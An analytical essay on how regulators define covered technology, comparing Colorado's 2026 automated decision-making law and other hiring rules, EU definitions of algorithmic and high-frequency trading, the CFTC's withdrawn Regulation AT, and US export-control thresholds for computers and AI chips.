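Colorado's 2024 law regulated any "high-risk artificial intelligence system", meaning one that made a consequential decision about a person or was a "substantial factor" in making it. A factor could be substantial if it was capable of altering the outcome. The law never took effect. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* recounts that technology companies warned its costs would drive firms away from the state. The legislature postponed the start to June 2026 and failed twice in 2025 to agree on amendments. A working group then drafted a replacement. After a federal lawsuit challenged the 2024 law, the attorney general said he would not enforce it while the state prepared the replacement, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

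Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement for the Colorado AI Act, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly), on May 14, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a pending challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The new law drops "artificial intelligence" from its main term and regulates "automated decision-making technology", which it defines as technology that processes personal data and uses computation to generate output for making, guiding or assisting a decision about an individual. Its duties apply if someone uses the technology to "materially influence" a consequential decision in a field such as employment, lending, insurance or housing.

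Under that test, the output must be "a non-de minimis factor" in the decision, meaning one that is not too small to matter. It must also affect the outcome, including by "constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying, or otherwise meaningfully altering" how someone makes the decision. "Incidental, trivial, or clerical uses" do not count. The 2024 law required only the capability to alter an outcome, so the new wording is narrower here. It is also harder to apply, because someone has to work out what a recruiter would have done without the score. The attorney general may issue presumptions and examples to help.

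The new law excludes calculators, databases, spell-checkers, firewalls and a dozen or so other tools. Unlike California, it does not generally require that these tools not replace human judgment. Spreadsheets are excluded only if a person has to do the analysis and the spreadsheet works without "machine learning, foundation models, or large language models". The legislature thus removed the technique from the definition but put it back in an exclusion. This condition accounts for spreadsheets that gain machine learning years after the law passes, but it may not last well. If the standard office spreadsheet comes with a built-in language model, it is unclear whether a manager who never opens that feature still has an exempt spreadsheet.

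The legislature also addressed software that writes a paragraph about a candidate. The law excludes tools that people use solely to "summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information for human review". A related exemption for summaries applies only if the system produces no score, recommendation or "other inference" that materially influences the decision. The law therefore doesn't cover a neutral summary, but it probably does cover a paragraph that recommends one candidate over another.

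General chatbots are exempt if no one configures or intends them for consequential decisions and their terms prohibit that use. A manager who pastes 50 résumés into a chatbot and asks for the best five presumably intends to use it for such a decision, so the exemption wouldn't help the employer. The chatbot's developer would probably have no duties to the employer, because those duties depend on how the developer marketed or configured the product.

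Adding a human reviewer can take a tool outside California's definition, but not Colorado's. In Colorado, a rejected person may request human review afterwards, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must consider the primary evidence and not default to the system's output. Companies must also give notice that they use the technology and, within 30 days of an adverse decision, describe its role. Holland & Knight (2026) points out that these duties are lighter than those of 2024, which included risk-management programmes and annual impact assessments. Britain made a similar trade in 2025 when it widened its definition and relaxed the rule.

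Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the law, and the legislature budgeted $46,190 for enforcement in the first year, assuming it would take four-tenths of one employee's time. A rejected applicant who receives no notice will not know whether the employer broke the law or used no covered tool, so Colorado may have its own version of null compliance.

### One hiring process

A retail chain uses the same process to hire billing clerks in New York City, Los Angeles and Denver. A trained model scores 900 applicants and automatically rejects the 600 with the lowest scores. A recruiter considers the other 300, weighing the score, the résumé and a written test equally. A language model then summarises each of the 30 finalists' files for the manager who will interview them.

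| Step | New York City | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model rejects 600 people | Covered, because nothing else counts | Covered, because no person takes part | Covered |
| The recruiter weighs the score equally with two other things | Not covered | Not covered, if the recruiter understands the score and can depart from it | Covered, if the score changes who becomes a finalist |
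| The language model summarises 30 files | Probably not covered | Not covered, because the manager decides | Not covered, unless the summary contains a recommendation or other inference that sways the manager |

If the chain replaced the trained model with a points scale written by a manager, New York City's law would no longer cover the first step, but the other two laws probably still would. The chain could also ask a recruiter to glance at the 600 rejected files. In California, this would not avoid the law unless the recruiter reviewed other relevant information and had the authority to disagree. New York City's rule sets no standard for the reviewer, so the chain could argue that it had considered something besides the score. If it gave the score no more than equal weight on paper, the Department would have difficulty proving that the score had counted for more.

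### The case for a narrow definition

Narrow wording has advantages. Nearly every office decision now passes through software, and the broadest drafts would have required notices even when the software did little more than arrange information. California's final test is the easiest of the three to check, because an inspector can find out whether a reviewer had training, information and authority. Wright and colleagues accepted that the way out of New York City's law could encourage employers to rely less on their tools.

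But it can also encourage employers to change only how they describe their hiring. Applicants cannot see the difference, and may be able to consult an audit at one company but not at another that uses the same model. Wright and colleagues recommended defining the systems the law covers by their purpose. The law would then apply to any system that produces a simplified score or ranking from job seekers' data, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result or how the developer built the system.

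Under this proposal, employers would no longer decide whether a tool is covered, and the law would also cover the manager's points scale. It would cost more, because an employer would need an audit even for a score that its recruiters mostly ignore. That expense seems reasonable in New York City, where the audit is the main burden and the law bans no tool. But the proposal still depends on a score or ranking, so a tool that wrote only paragraphs could remain outside it.

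## "Algorithmic trading" and "high-frequency trading"

In California, hiring software can fall outside the privacy rules if a trained reviewer also considers other information. Human review makes much less difference under European financial law. A firm engages in "algorithmic trading" if a program sets the price, size or timing of its order on a stock exchange. The EU's markets regulator thinks this is still true if a trader approves the order before it goes out.

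MiFID II, a 2014 EU directive on financial markets that has applied since January 2018, defines "algorithmic trading". Its drafters accepted that computers had made trading cheaper and easier, but feared that programs might overload an exchange with messages, send duplicate or mistaken orders, or overreact to events and make price swings worse. Two American accidents had already shown the danger. In the "Flash Crash" of May 6, 2010, the prices of many shares and share-index futures plunged and recovered very quickly, and in 2012 a coding error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million.

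### One definition inside another

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA)'s *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2021) sets out the MiFID II directive's definitions of algorithmic and high-frequency trading. The directive defines algorithmic trading as trading in which "a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders", with "limited or no human intervention". These parameters include whether to place an order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it afterwards. The definition excludes systems that only route orders to trading venues (exchanges and similar platforms), confirm them, process them without determining any parameter, or deal with completed trades.

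This definition depends on what the program does and how much a human is involved, not on how the program works. It therefore covers both a neural network that predicts prices and a one-line rule that sells a share when it falls below €20.

High-frequency trading is a kind of algorithmic trading that meets three further conditions. The firm must use infrastructure "intended to minimise" delays, such as a server in the exchange's own data centre. Its system must initiate, generate, route or execute orders "without human intervention for individual trades or orders". It must also send orders, quotes or cancellations at a high rate during the day.

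A firm engaged in algorithmic trading must test and control its algorithms, notify its national regulator and the regulators of the venues where it trades, and give its national regulator information about the algorithms on request. A firm that uses a high-frequency technique must also be authorised as an investment firm, even if it trades only its own money and would otherwise be exempt. It must keep time-ordered records of all its orders, including cancelled orders.

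### One parameter is enough

Suppose a program alerts a fund manager that a share price has dropped, and the manager types in an order for 50,000 shares. According to ESMA's *Algorithmic trading* (2017), one of its published answers to industry questions, this is not algorithmic trading because the program only informed a person. If a second program sends the whole order to the exchange with the best price, that is simple routing, which the directive excludes.

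If the program instead cuts the order into 500 orders of 100 shares and sends them through the afternoon, the fund manager's broker is engaged in algorithmic trading. ESMA's *Direct Electronic Access (DEA) and algorithmic trading* (2022) gives slicing as an example, along with software that automatically sends the unfilled part of an order to another venue. A simple router chooses only the venue and leaves the order, including its size, unchanged. A "smart" router that changes anything else meets the definition, even if the person who placed the order thinks of it as routine infrastructure.

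Article 18 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016) interprets "limited or no human intervention" more broadly still. The condition is met if a system makes decisions at any stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing orders "according to pre-determined parameters". UETA's drafters had used similar wording, "preset programming", in 1999, and a model that learns its own trading rules fits such wording loosely. This loose fit has made little difference so far. ESMA (2026) includes strategies driven by machine learning among its examples of algorithmic trading, and the main definition depends on what the software decides about the order, regardless of how it decides.

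### Two messages a second

Article 19 of the European Commission's regulation sets the threshold for a "high" message rate, which the directive did not quantify. A firm meets the condition if it sends, on average, at least two messages a second in any single financial instrument on a trading venue, or at least four a second across all instruments on the venue.

ESMA's *Direct Electronic Access (DEA) and algorithmic trading* (2019) tells firms to use each instrument's trading hours when calculating message rates. For a share that trades for 8.5 hours (30,600 seconds) a day, the threshold of two messages a second is 61,200 messages a day. Cancellations count as messages, so a program reaches this threshold by placing and cancelling one order every second. The threshold of four messages a second across a venue with the same hours is 122,400 a day. For a futures contract that trades 22 hours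 a day, the two-per-second threshold would be 158,400.

Messages count only if they concern instruments with a liquid market and the firm sent them when dealing on its own account, not for clients. A firm that gives customers direct access to the exchange through its own trading code leaves out their messages as well. The table applies these rules to a firm that sends the same number of messages every day and meets the other two conditions. It applies the test to each venue separately, as the wording suggests.

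| Messages per 8.5-hour day | Rate that counts | High-frequency? |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 for its own account, in one liquid share on one exchange | 3.3 a second | Yes |
| The same 100,000, split evenly between two exchanges | 1.6 a second on each | No |
| The same 100,000 on one exchange, but half of them for clients | 1.6 a second | No |
| 100,000 for its own account, spread evenly over 40 liquid shares on one exchange | 3.3 a second in all, under 0.1 in each share | No |
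| 130,000 for its own account, spread in the same way | 4.2 a second in all | Yes |
| 100,000 for its own account, in one illiquid share | None | No |

The exchange's computers handle the same load in the first row and the third. A firm could also split its trading between two subsidiaries, since Article 19 has no rule for adding together the messages of companies in the same group. It does, however, count messages from trading that a firm has arranged so as to avoid executing on its own account.

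An average also hides bursts. A program that sent 50,000 messages in the first minute after the market opened and then sent no more would average 1.6 messages a second over the day, despite having sent 833 a second in that minute, the kind of burst that worried the drafters.

Under ESMA's *High-Frequency Trading (HFT) technique* (2017), firms must review their own activity at least once a month. They can ask the venue for an estimate of their message rate, but they remain responsible for checking that it includes only the messages that count.

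### Measuring how long orders last

The European Commission chose these numbers over a quite different test. FIA (2015), a report by the Futures Industry Association, describes the options that ESMA offered in 2014. Under one of them, each venue would have measured how long orders lasted before traders changed or cancelled them. A firm would have counted as high-frequency if the median lifetime of its orders was well below the venue's median. ESMA suggested setting the threshold between the 20th and 40th percentiles.

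Such a test has the advantage of updating itself, since the threshold moves when everyone trades faster. ESMA economists Bouveret, Guillaumie and colleagues (2014) had noted that year, in *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets*, that a fixed limit in milliseconds suits a study of a single point in time but ignores technical progress, while a relative limit, if regulators calibrate it carefully, does not.

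The economists also measured how much the choice of definition matters, using trades in 100 European shares in May 2013. Firms whose main business was high-frequency trading accounted for 24% of the value traded. Classifying by the lifetime of orders instead raised the share to 43%. Most of the difference came from investment banks, which traded quickly in some shares but were not specialist firms. The economists treated the two figures as lower and upper bounds.

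Firms raised several objections to the lifetime test. A firm's status would depend on how its competitors behaved, so it could move in and out of the category without changing anything. Without a minimum speed, every venue would have high-frequency traders, even one where people entered all the orders by hand. The test would also be easy to game. A firm that places 1,000 orders, cancels 600 within a tenth of a second and leaves the other 400 for several minutes has a median order lifetime of under a tenth of a second. If it adds 300 orders at prices nobody would accept and cancels them an hour later, its median rises to several minutes, though its fast trading has not changed. To stay below two messages a second, a firm at least has to send fewer messages in one place, but this trick would send the exchange more.

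Most respondents to ESMA's first consultation preferred a fixed rate, partly because Germany already had a similar rule that worked. A fixed rate is easy to calculate in advance. A rate of two messages a second separates computers from people, since nobody enters and cancels an order every second all day, but it separates fast computers from slow ones less well. Bouveret and colleagues found that specialist high-frequency firms changed or cancelled 40% of their orders in less than a fifth of a second. An average of two messages a second over a day is modest for such a firm.

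### ESMA's review

Trading kept getting faster for anyone willing to pay for it. In a December 2020 consultation, ESMA therefore asked whether the thresholds for high-frequency trading were still valid, and whether a static rate was a sensible way to define it at all.

In figures collected from 52 trading venues in 24 countries, high-frequency trading made up about 60% of share volume in 2018 and 2019. The 2013 figures of 24% and 43% aren't directly comparable because they used other definitions and a small sample. Bond trading was almost entirely non-algorithmic until mid-2019, but by the third quarter of that year about 80% of it was algorithmic, though almost none of that was high-frequency. About 70% of derivatives trading was still non-algorithmic at the end of 2019.

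About half of the respondents were broadly content with the definition of high-frequency trading. Many others thought it covered too many firms, and wanted to exclude market makers (firms that continuously offer to buy and sell) or trades that hedge a client's business. A couple wanted to count client messages too, arguing that fast technology is no less risky when a firm uses it for clients. Some proposed higher thresholds, or measures of delay and bandwidth that venues would help to recalibrate regularly. Others objected that adjustable criteria would leave firms unsure of their status. ESMA found too little reason for change and recommended keeping both the definition and its numerical thresholds.

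The two-message threshold may have stayed the same partly because so little depended on it. National regulators told ESMA that they had never authorised a firm solely because it used a high-frequency technique. Such firms were usually exchange members or had direct electronic access to an exchange, and either was already enough to require authorisation. The threshold still determined which firms had to keep more detailed records. ESMA also proposed to drop the authorisation requirement for firms that traded only their own money through another firm's direct access, unless they used high-frequency techniques. ESMA had just declined to change the threshold, but this proposal would have made it more important.

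### The trader who approves the order

On February 26, 2026, ESMA (2026) announced a briefing for national regulators, who had been supervising algorithmic trading in different ways. The briefing is not binding, but the law firm CMS, in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, advised firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

In the briefing, ESMA observes that professional trading without computer algorithms "can be considered an exception nowadays" and that firms licensed to trade on their own account are most likely engaged in algorithmic trading. Many firms require a trader to authorise orders, one at a time or in batches, before they go to the exchange. Some of these firms may argue that they do not trade algorithmically, since the definition requires "limited or no human intervention". ESMA answers that an algorithm still determined the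 order's parameters, even if a trader approved the order. On its reading, a system falls outside the definition only if a person determines every parameter.

The reading makes sense if "intervention" means setting the parameters, because a trader who clicks "send" has not set any. But it means the phrase "limited or no human intervention" adds very little to the definition. A trader who changes the price of every order a program suggests, but accepts its quantities, has intervened a good deal and still falls within the definition. If a firm challenged the reading in court, a judge who started from the text might give the phrase more weight, much as the U.S. Supreme Court did with "using a random or sequential number generator".

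ESMA has the better policy argument. A trader who approves a batch of 300 orders will probably not notice that one has an extra zero. The employee who clicks "refuse" on a loan application presents the same difficulty, but here a regulator doesn't have to judge how carefully the person looked. Human involvement still matters in the definition of high-frequency trading, which requires the system to act without intervention in individual orders. A trader approving orders and cancellations at the threshold rate would have about a second for each one, so a firm could not plausibly keep this up all day.

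ESMA also had to define "algorithm", because it feared that firms would otherwise report too few of them and leave some untested, particularly those inside software bought from outside suppliers. It defined the term as any computerised rules that set at least one detail of an order "autonomously". Firms must also test each trading "strategy" before using it, but the directive doesn't specify where one strategy ends and the next begins, so some firms may count many instruments and venues as a single strategy while others claim to have thousands. ESMA now describes a strategy as decision logic that pursues a defined objective, such as market making, and produces behaviour that a supervisor can observe.

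### Regulation AT

The United States tried a similar approach and dropped it. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) supervises the markets in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell things such as wheat, oil or a share index at a later date. In December 2015 it unanimously proposed Regulation Automated Trading ("Regulation AT"), and CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016) revised it in November 2016.

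The CFTC's definition of algorithmic trading was much like the European one but included simple routers, because the agency thought a faulty router could disrupt a market as badly as any other system. It left out only orders for which a person had typed in every detail and a computer had no further discretion. ESMA reached almost the same boundary by interpretation ten years later.

A definition this broad needed a separate limit, because the proposal would have made some firms register with the CFTC for the first time. The 2015 version would have required a firm to register if it traded its own money algorithmically and had direct electronic access to an exchange. The CFTC estimated that the rules would cover 420 firms, including those already registered. Commenters put the number in the thousands. The Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, calculated that registered fund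 operators and trading advisers alone would account for 1,270 if only half of them used an algorithmic system to execute orders.

The CFTC then added a threshold of 20,000 contracts traded per day, averaged over six months and across all products and exchanges. This reduced its estimate of the firms covered to about 120. It had considered measures like ESMA's, which use message counts and order lifetimes, but preferred completed trades because they are central to how a market sets prices and transfers risk. Under this test, a program that sent a million messages a day and traded 5,000 contracts would not make its owner register. The CFTC partly covered that gap by requiring brokers to put risk controls on all other electronic orders.

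Critics called any such number arbitrary, and several warned that firms would find ways around it. The CFTC responded with two rules in its proposal. The first required a firm to add to its own trading that of every company that it controlled, that controlled it, or that was under common control with it, so two sister companies trading 12,000 contracts each would exceed the threshold. The second banned trading through several entities to avoid registration, for example by stopping one company's trading halfway through the year and continuing through a new one. The first rule is easier to enforce because it depends on ownership, not motive. Article 19 of the European regulation has neither rule.

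The most bitter dispute was over the source code of trading programs, which firms regard as their most valuable secret. The 2015 version would have made firms keep their code and open it to inspection under the ordinary record-keeping rules, without a subpoena. In 2016 the CFTC instead proposed that it could see the code only with a subpoena or a "special call" approved by the commissioners. By then the definition determined who would have to hand over trade secrets as well as who needed risk controls, so firms had a strong reason to want it narrow.

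### From "algorithmic" to "electronic"

In June 2020 the CFTC voted three to two to withdraw the whole proposal. *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) rejects three of its features in particular: registration for firms that hold no customer money, access to source code without a subpoena, and detailed lists of required controls.

The chairman, Heath Tarbert, argued that Regulation AT assumed automated trading was inherently riskier than other electronic trading. He also said that it would have "frozen in time" a set of controls chosen in 2015. Since then, futures volumes had grown by more than half and markets had gone through their highest volatility on record. His second objection applies to the controls but not to the definition, which named no technique and would probably have lasted. It also applies to the 20,000-contract threshold. As volumes grew, a fixed number would have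 covered more firms, and the CFTC could have raised it only through another formal rulemaking. A threshold based on an AI model's training compute is exposed to the same kind of growth.

At the same meeting the CFTC proposed three "Risk Principles" for exchanges, which it adopted that December. Exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions linked to electronic trading, put risk controls on all electronic orders, and tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. An exchange complies if its measures are reasonably designed. The principles don't use the term "algorithmic trading", so nobody has to decide whether a router or a trader's click falls within it. They covered nearly the whole market from the start, because about 96% of futures trading was already electronic.

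The two dissenters, Rostin Behnam and Dan Berkovitz, objected to discarding a proposal they thought had value. Behnam pointed out that the CFTC had not defined the principles' key terms, including "market disruption" and "system anomaly", or explained what "reasonably designed" required. Regulation AT had filled more than six pages, and the principles were three sentences long. "This is not a miracle of brevity," he wrote. He thought the principles required nothing new of exchanges, while the CFTC kept a "blank check" to decide later what the words meant. Berkovitz supported seeking comment on the principles but worried they were too general to work.

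Behnam was right that the uncertainty had moved, from what counts as an algorithm, which a firm's lawyers would have argued about under Regulation AT, to what counts as a disruption and whether an exchange's precautions were reasonable. Arguments about these new questions will mostly take place after something has gone wrong. Tarbert replied that exchanges know their own systems better than a regulator does and have good reason to keep them running. An episode in late 2019 supports both views. The volume of data in one interest-rate futures market rose tenfold within weeks, and the exchange responded by raising its penalties for excessive messages and cutting off repeat offenders. Behnam thought a CFTC rule on message limits could have prevented the surge.

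### When nearly everyone is covered

The European definition of algorithmic trading still seems to serve its purpose, even though almost every professional trader now meets it. The drafters wanted firms to test and supervise programs that set the details of orders, and as those programs have spread, the duties have come to cover more firms without any change to the wording. The definition would be far too broad if it imposed the same burden on a broker with one order-slicing tool as on a firm that runs hundreds of competing strategies, but ESMA expects less testing of simpler systems.

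The definition has become less informative to regulators. When only some firms used algorithms, regulators could use notifications to identify which firms to examine. In ESMA's 2021 figures, 18 countries had received 246 notifications from their own firms. If nearly every firm notifies, the list is little more useful than a register of professional traders. Supervisors instead need to know which program caused a burst of strange orders, which is why part of ESMA's 2026 briefing covers what counts as one strategy.

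The high-frequency definition was meant to identify firms that needed closer attention, and it has worked less well. By 2018 it covered most share trading, and according to the regulators, its main consequence, the authorisation requirement, had never applied to a firm that did not need authorisation anyway. A capacity requirement in the same body of rules is better designed. Firms must show that their systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades they reached in the previous six months. The requirement rises with the firm's own activity, and moving messages to another venue doesn't lower it unless that also reduces the load on the firm's systems.

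It is harder to say how much the breadth of a definition affects market safety. In 2022, more than four years after MiFID II began to apply, a flash crash hit the Nordic stock markets. ESMA and the national regulators then checked how firms across the EU limited the price and size of their orders before sending them. Most firms had such controls, but these varied widely and were not always robust.

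## Performance limits on exported computers

The United States restricts sales of powerful computers to countries such as China and Russia because weapons designers and codebreakers could use them. A seller can't measure that danger, so the Commerce Department, which issues export licences, uses a computer's speed as a proxy. A fixed speed limit covers more computers as they get faster, just as a threshold of 20,000 futures contracts a day would have covered more firms as trading grew. Computers got faster much more quickly than futures trading expanded, and the department has changed both the limits and the formula for measuring speed many times since the early 1990s.

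### A limit that rose a thousandfold

In 1991 the Department adopted a measure called composite theoretical performance, expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, explained that the measure reflected a machine's raw speed, not how well it would run a particular program.

From 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Most of the arguments were about the third, which included China, Russia, India and Israel. The table shows the speed above which a buyer in that tier needed a licence. The 1992 and 1994 limits came before the tiers. The dates come from GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) and McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006).

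| Date | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) | How long the civilian limit lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 | About 2 years |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 | About 2 years |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 | 3½ years |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 2,000, then 6,500 from January 2000 | 6 months |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 6,500 | 7 months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | Just over 4 months |
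| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | About a year |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | Just over 4 years, until a new measure replaced MTOPS |

A law Congress passed in 1997 made the speed thresholds harder to update. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above a certain speed to a tier 3 country, even if it needed no licence. Any increase in that notification level needed about six months to take effect. In August 2000 the President raised the notification level to 28,000 MTOPS, effective the following February, by which time the limit for licences was already 85,000.

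### The desktop computer of 1999

In autumn 1999, a desktop computer with a single processor could legally be a "high performance computer". GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) put Motorola's G4 processor, used in Apple's new desktop, at 2,469 MTOPS and AMD's Athlon at 2,130. Both exceeded 2,000 MTOPS, which was still the notification level and the licence limit for military buyers. A company selling one of these computers to a civilian buyer in Israel had to notify the Commerce Department first. The sale would not have needed a licence unless a government agency objected, since the civilian limit had just risen to 12,300.

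President Clinton's administration based its new limits largely on the computers manufacturers were about to sell. Intel expected computers with four and eight of its Pentium processors to reach 6,250 and 12,251 MTOPS by July 2000, and the limits announced in 1999 were 6,500 and 12,300. The industry then expected a machine of 26,000 MTOPS, and in August 2000 the President set the limit at 28,000. The 2002 limit of 190,000 matched the rating of a popular type of server with 32 Itanium processors.

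In a 1999 report to Congress, the administration said that computers at every speed had military uses, so no limit could separate the dangerous machines from the harmless ones. It raised the limits because it thought the faster machines were too common to control. GAO was unconvinced that they were as common abroad as the report implied, because American companies and their partners dominated the market for the faster ones.

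The simplest way for a threshold to fail is for computers to get faster until the unchanged rule covers ordinary products. Raising the limit fixes this but gives up some of the rule's original purpose, because a computer that could help to design a weapon in 1996 could still do so in 2002. Engineers designed the F-22, the most advanced American fighter of its day, with a 958-MTOPS supercomputer, and by 2004 most new desktops ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. When the President raised the limit to 28,000, his report discussed 22 military uses of computers up to that speed, while a study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had listed 172.

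### Clusters

The licence limits also rested on the assumption that a buyer who wanted great computing power had to buy one very fast machine. By the late 1990s universities were networking ordinary computers to share the work on a single problem, a practice known as clustering. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, confirmed in February 2000 that clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the President would set in August. Connecting the machines added only 10 to 30% to their cost, and some of the software was free on the Internet. One cluster was running at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country.

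GAO concluded that controls on individual machines were ineffective. Raising the limit to 70,000 would not have helped, since a buyer could add more computers to a cluster. However, clusters were harder to run than to build, and some problems can't be divided into pieces that separate computers can work on at once. For those problems, a limit on single machines could still do some good. A Defense Department official wanted to keep controlling the specialised supercomputers that handled them. The industry sold roughly 300 of these machines a year.

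MTOPS was also a poor measure of a single computer's performance. It depended heavily on the processor's clock rate and left out how quickly the computer fetched data from memory or passed results between its parts. At a meeting in December 1997, officials, manufacturers and academics found that a computer's actual performance could differ from its MTOPS rating by a factor of two. They recommended reviewing any such measure every two years.

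Commerce's technical advisers considered several replacements. One was to count processors, but nobody agreed on what a processor was. Another was to use a standard benchmark, but some manufacturers warned that designers would get around it. Other experts suggested tying the limit to the published list of the world's 500 fastest computers, so that it would have updated automatically, like the percentile test that ESMA considered for high-frequency trading. None of these ideas dealt with clusters. In January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured ending the controls because there was no meaningful standard left, but the 1997 law required him to keep them.

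### Adjusted peak performance

After GAO's report, the Department's advisers convened a panel of officials and industry representatives to design a new measure. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, adopted one in December 2005. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added it to American rules on April 24, 2006, with *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

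The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only additions and multiplications of floating-point numbers at least 64 bits long, the high-precision arithmetic that scientists use to simulate physical processes. The exporter takes the maximum number of these operations each processor can perform in a second and multiplies it by a weight. The weight is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for any other processor. The sum over all processors is the computer's rating in "weighted teraflops", or trillions of weighted operations per second. For example, a machine with 100 non-vector processors that each perform up to 8 billion operations a second has a peak of 0.8 teraflops and a rating of 0.24 weighted teraflops. With vector processors of the same speed, the rating would be 0.72.

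The weights gave some credit for design as well as speed, which MTOPS had done badly. But the formula still rated the machine as shipped, not the cluster a buyer might build from it. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe critics who thought the change merely replaced one measure of relative speed with another.

A different problem appeared when governments began to worry about AI. Training an AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, but most of it can use numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which adjusted peak performance does not count. A chip could be excellent for AI and have a low rating. The formula measured roughly what its designers wanted, but it did not cover the new risk.

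### Chips designed to the limit

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau therefore set separate limits for AI chips. It scored each chip by multiplying the number of operations it could perform each second, in trillions, by the length of the numbers in bits. The limit was 4,800, the score of a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second. But a chip needed a licence only if it could also exchange data with other chips at more than 600 gigabytes a second. This second limit made sense because companies train large models on thousands of connected chips.

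Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800. According to Export Compliance Daily, the company developed them to comply with the 2022 rule. The A800 calculated as fast as Nvidia's restricted A100 but exchanged data more slowly, at 400 gigabytes a second, so it needed no licence. The Bureau later concluded that chips its limits did not cover could train AI models nearly as well as the ones it controlled.

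The 2022 limits were only weeks old and used a relevant measure, but they failed because a company designed a product to fit them. Nobody at Motorola had designed the G4 with an export limit in mind. A regulator can raise an outdated limit and replace a poor measure, but neither change works for long if designers build the next chip to fit the new rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the condition on data exchange, so a total of 4,800 alone was enough to require a licence. It also added a limit on "performance density", a chip's total divided by the area of its processing circuits in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a total of 1,600 needed a licence if its density was at least 5.92. Exporters had to notify the Bureau before sending chips in a band below these limits to China.

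The table applies both rules to invented data-centre chips on their way to China.

| Chip | Total | Area (mm²) | Density | Data exchange (GB/s) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and modern | 6,400 | 800 | 8.0 | 700 | Licence | Licence |
| The same chip with slower data exchange | 6,400 | 800 | 8.0 | 400 | Free | Licence |
| A quarter-size version | 1,600 | 200 | 8.0 | 700 | Free | Licence |
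| Just under the old limit | 4,700 | 800 | 5.9 | 700 | Free | Notification |
| Much slower | 2,300 | 800 | 2.9 | 700 | Free | Free |
| Large but old | 1,600 | 800 | 2.0 | 200 | Free | Free |

The density limit is mainly meant to stop buyers from getting around the limit on total performance by clustering smaller chips. A buyer could otherwise have replaced one large chip with four quarter-size ones, but cutting up a modern chip leaves its density unchanged. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains that a limit of 1,600 on total performance alone would have been too broad, because it would also have covered discontinued data-centre chips and gaming chips. The old chip in the last row has the same total as the quarter-size one, but their densities differ. The Bureau also counts all the chips on one circuit board together.

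The Bureau also tried to keep the new limits from covering more and more consumer products by excluding chips that were not designed or marketed for data centres and had a total processing performance below 4,800. This may only postpone the problem, because Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming chip, already exceeded 4,800 in 2023.

Nvidia again designed a chip for China, the H20. Its total was 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which the Bureau required notification for a chip of its density. The H20 calculated far more slowly than Nvidia's best chips but fetched data from memory very quickly, which is useful for running a finished AI model. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the chip anyway. GAO had found 25 years earlier that MTOPS left out memory speed, among other things.

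### Counting the whole data centre

The Bureau has since added memory bandwidth to its definitions. Its Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities (2026) set a higher threshold for chips bound for China. Officials now review an application case by case, instead of presuming they will refuse it, if the chip's total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The rule gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, so the Bureau seems once more to have set its limits to fit products already on sale.

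A Chinese company could also rent time on chips in another country, which a limit on exports to China does not prevent. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 applies the measure to whole data centres. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides a total processing performance of more than 12,000,000 to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. That threshold equals 2,500 chips that each score 4,800.

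The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading the same chips over five connected sites. Sites that share no work would presumably still count separately. Adding up the chips probably overstates what a cluster can do, because chips lose time exchanging results, and GAO made the same objection to adding up MTOPS. Still, a limit on the whole installation is harder to get around by buying more small chips. The Bureau's October 2022 controls had already used such a limit for items for supercomputers in China, which the Bureau defined by their combined speed within a set volume. Wang (2026) reported in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* that the November 2026 rule also gives the Commerce Secretary wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards.

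### The case for a number

Supporters of MTOPS argued that an imperfect measure was better than none because it gave everyone a common way to classify a computer. The argument has some merit because engineers can measure a chip's performance. Under the January 2026 rule, an independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment to China that qualifies for case-by-case review. Whether New York City's hiring law covers a program is harder to check, because it depends on how much weight a recruiter gives the program's score, which an inspector can hardly find out. A limit on an AI model's training compute is also harder to check, since a laboratory can't measure that compute from the finished model.

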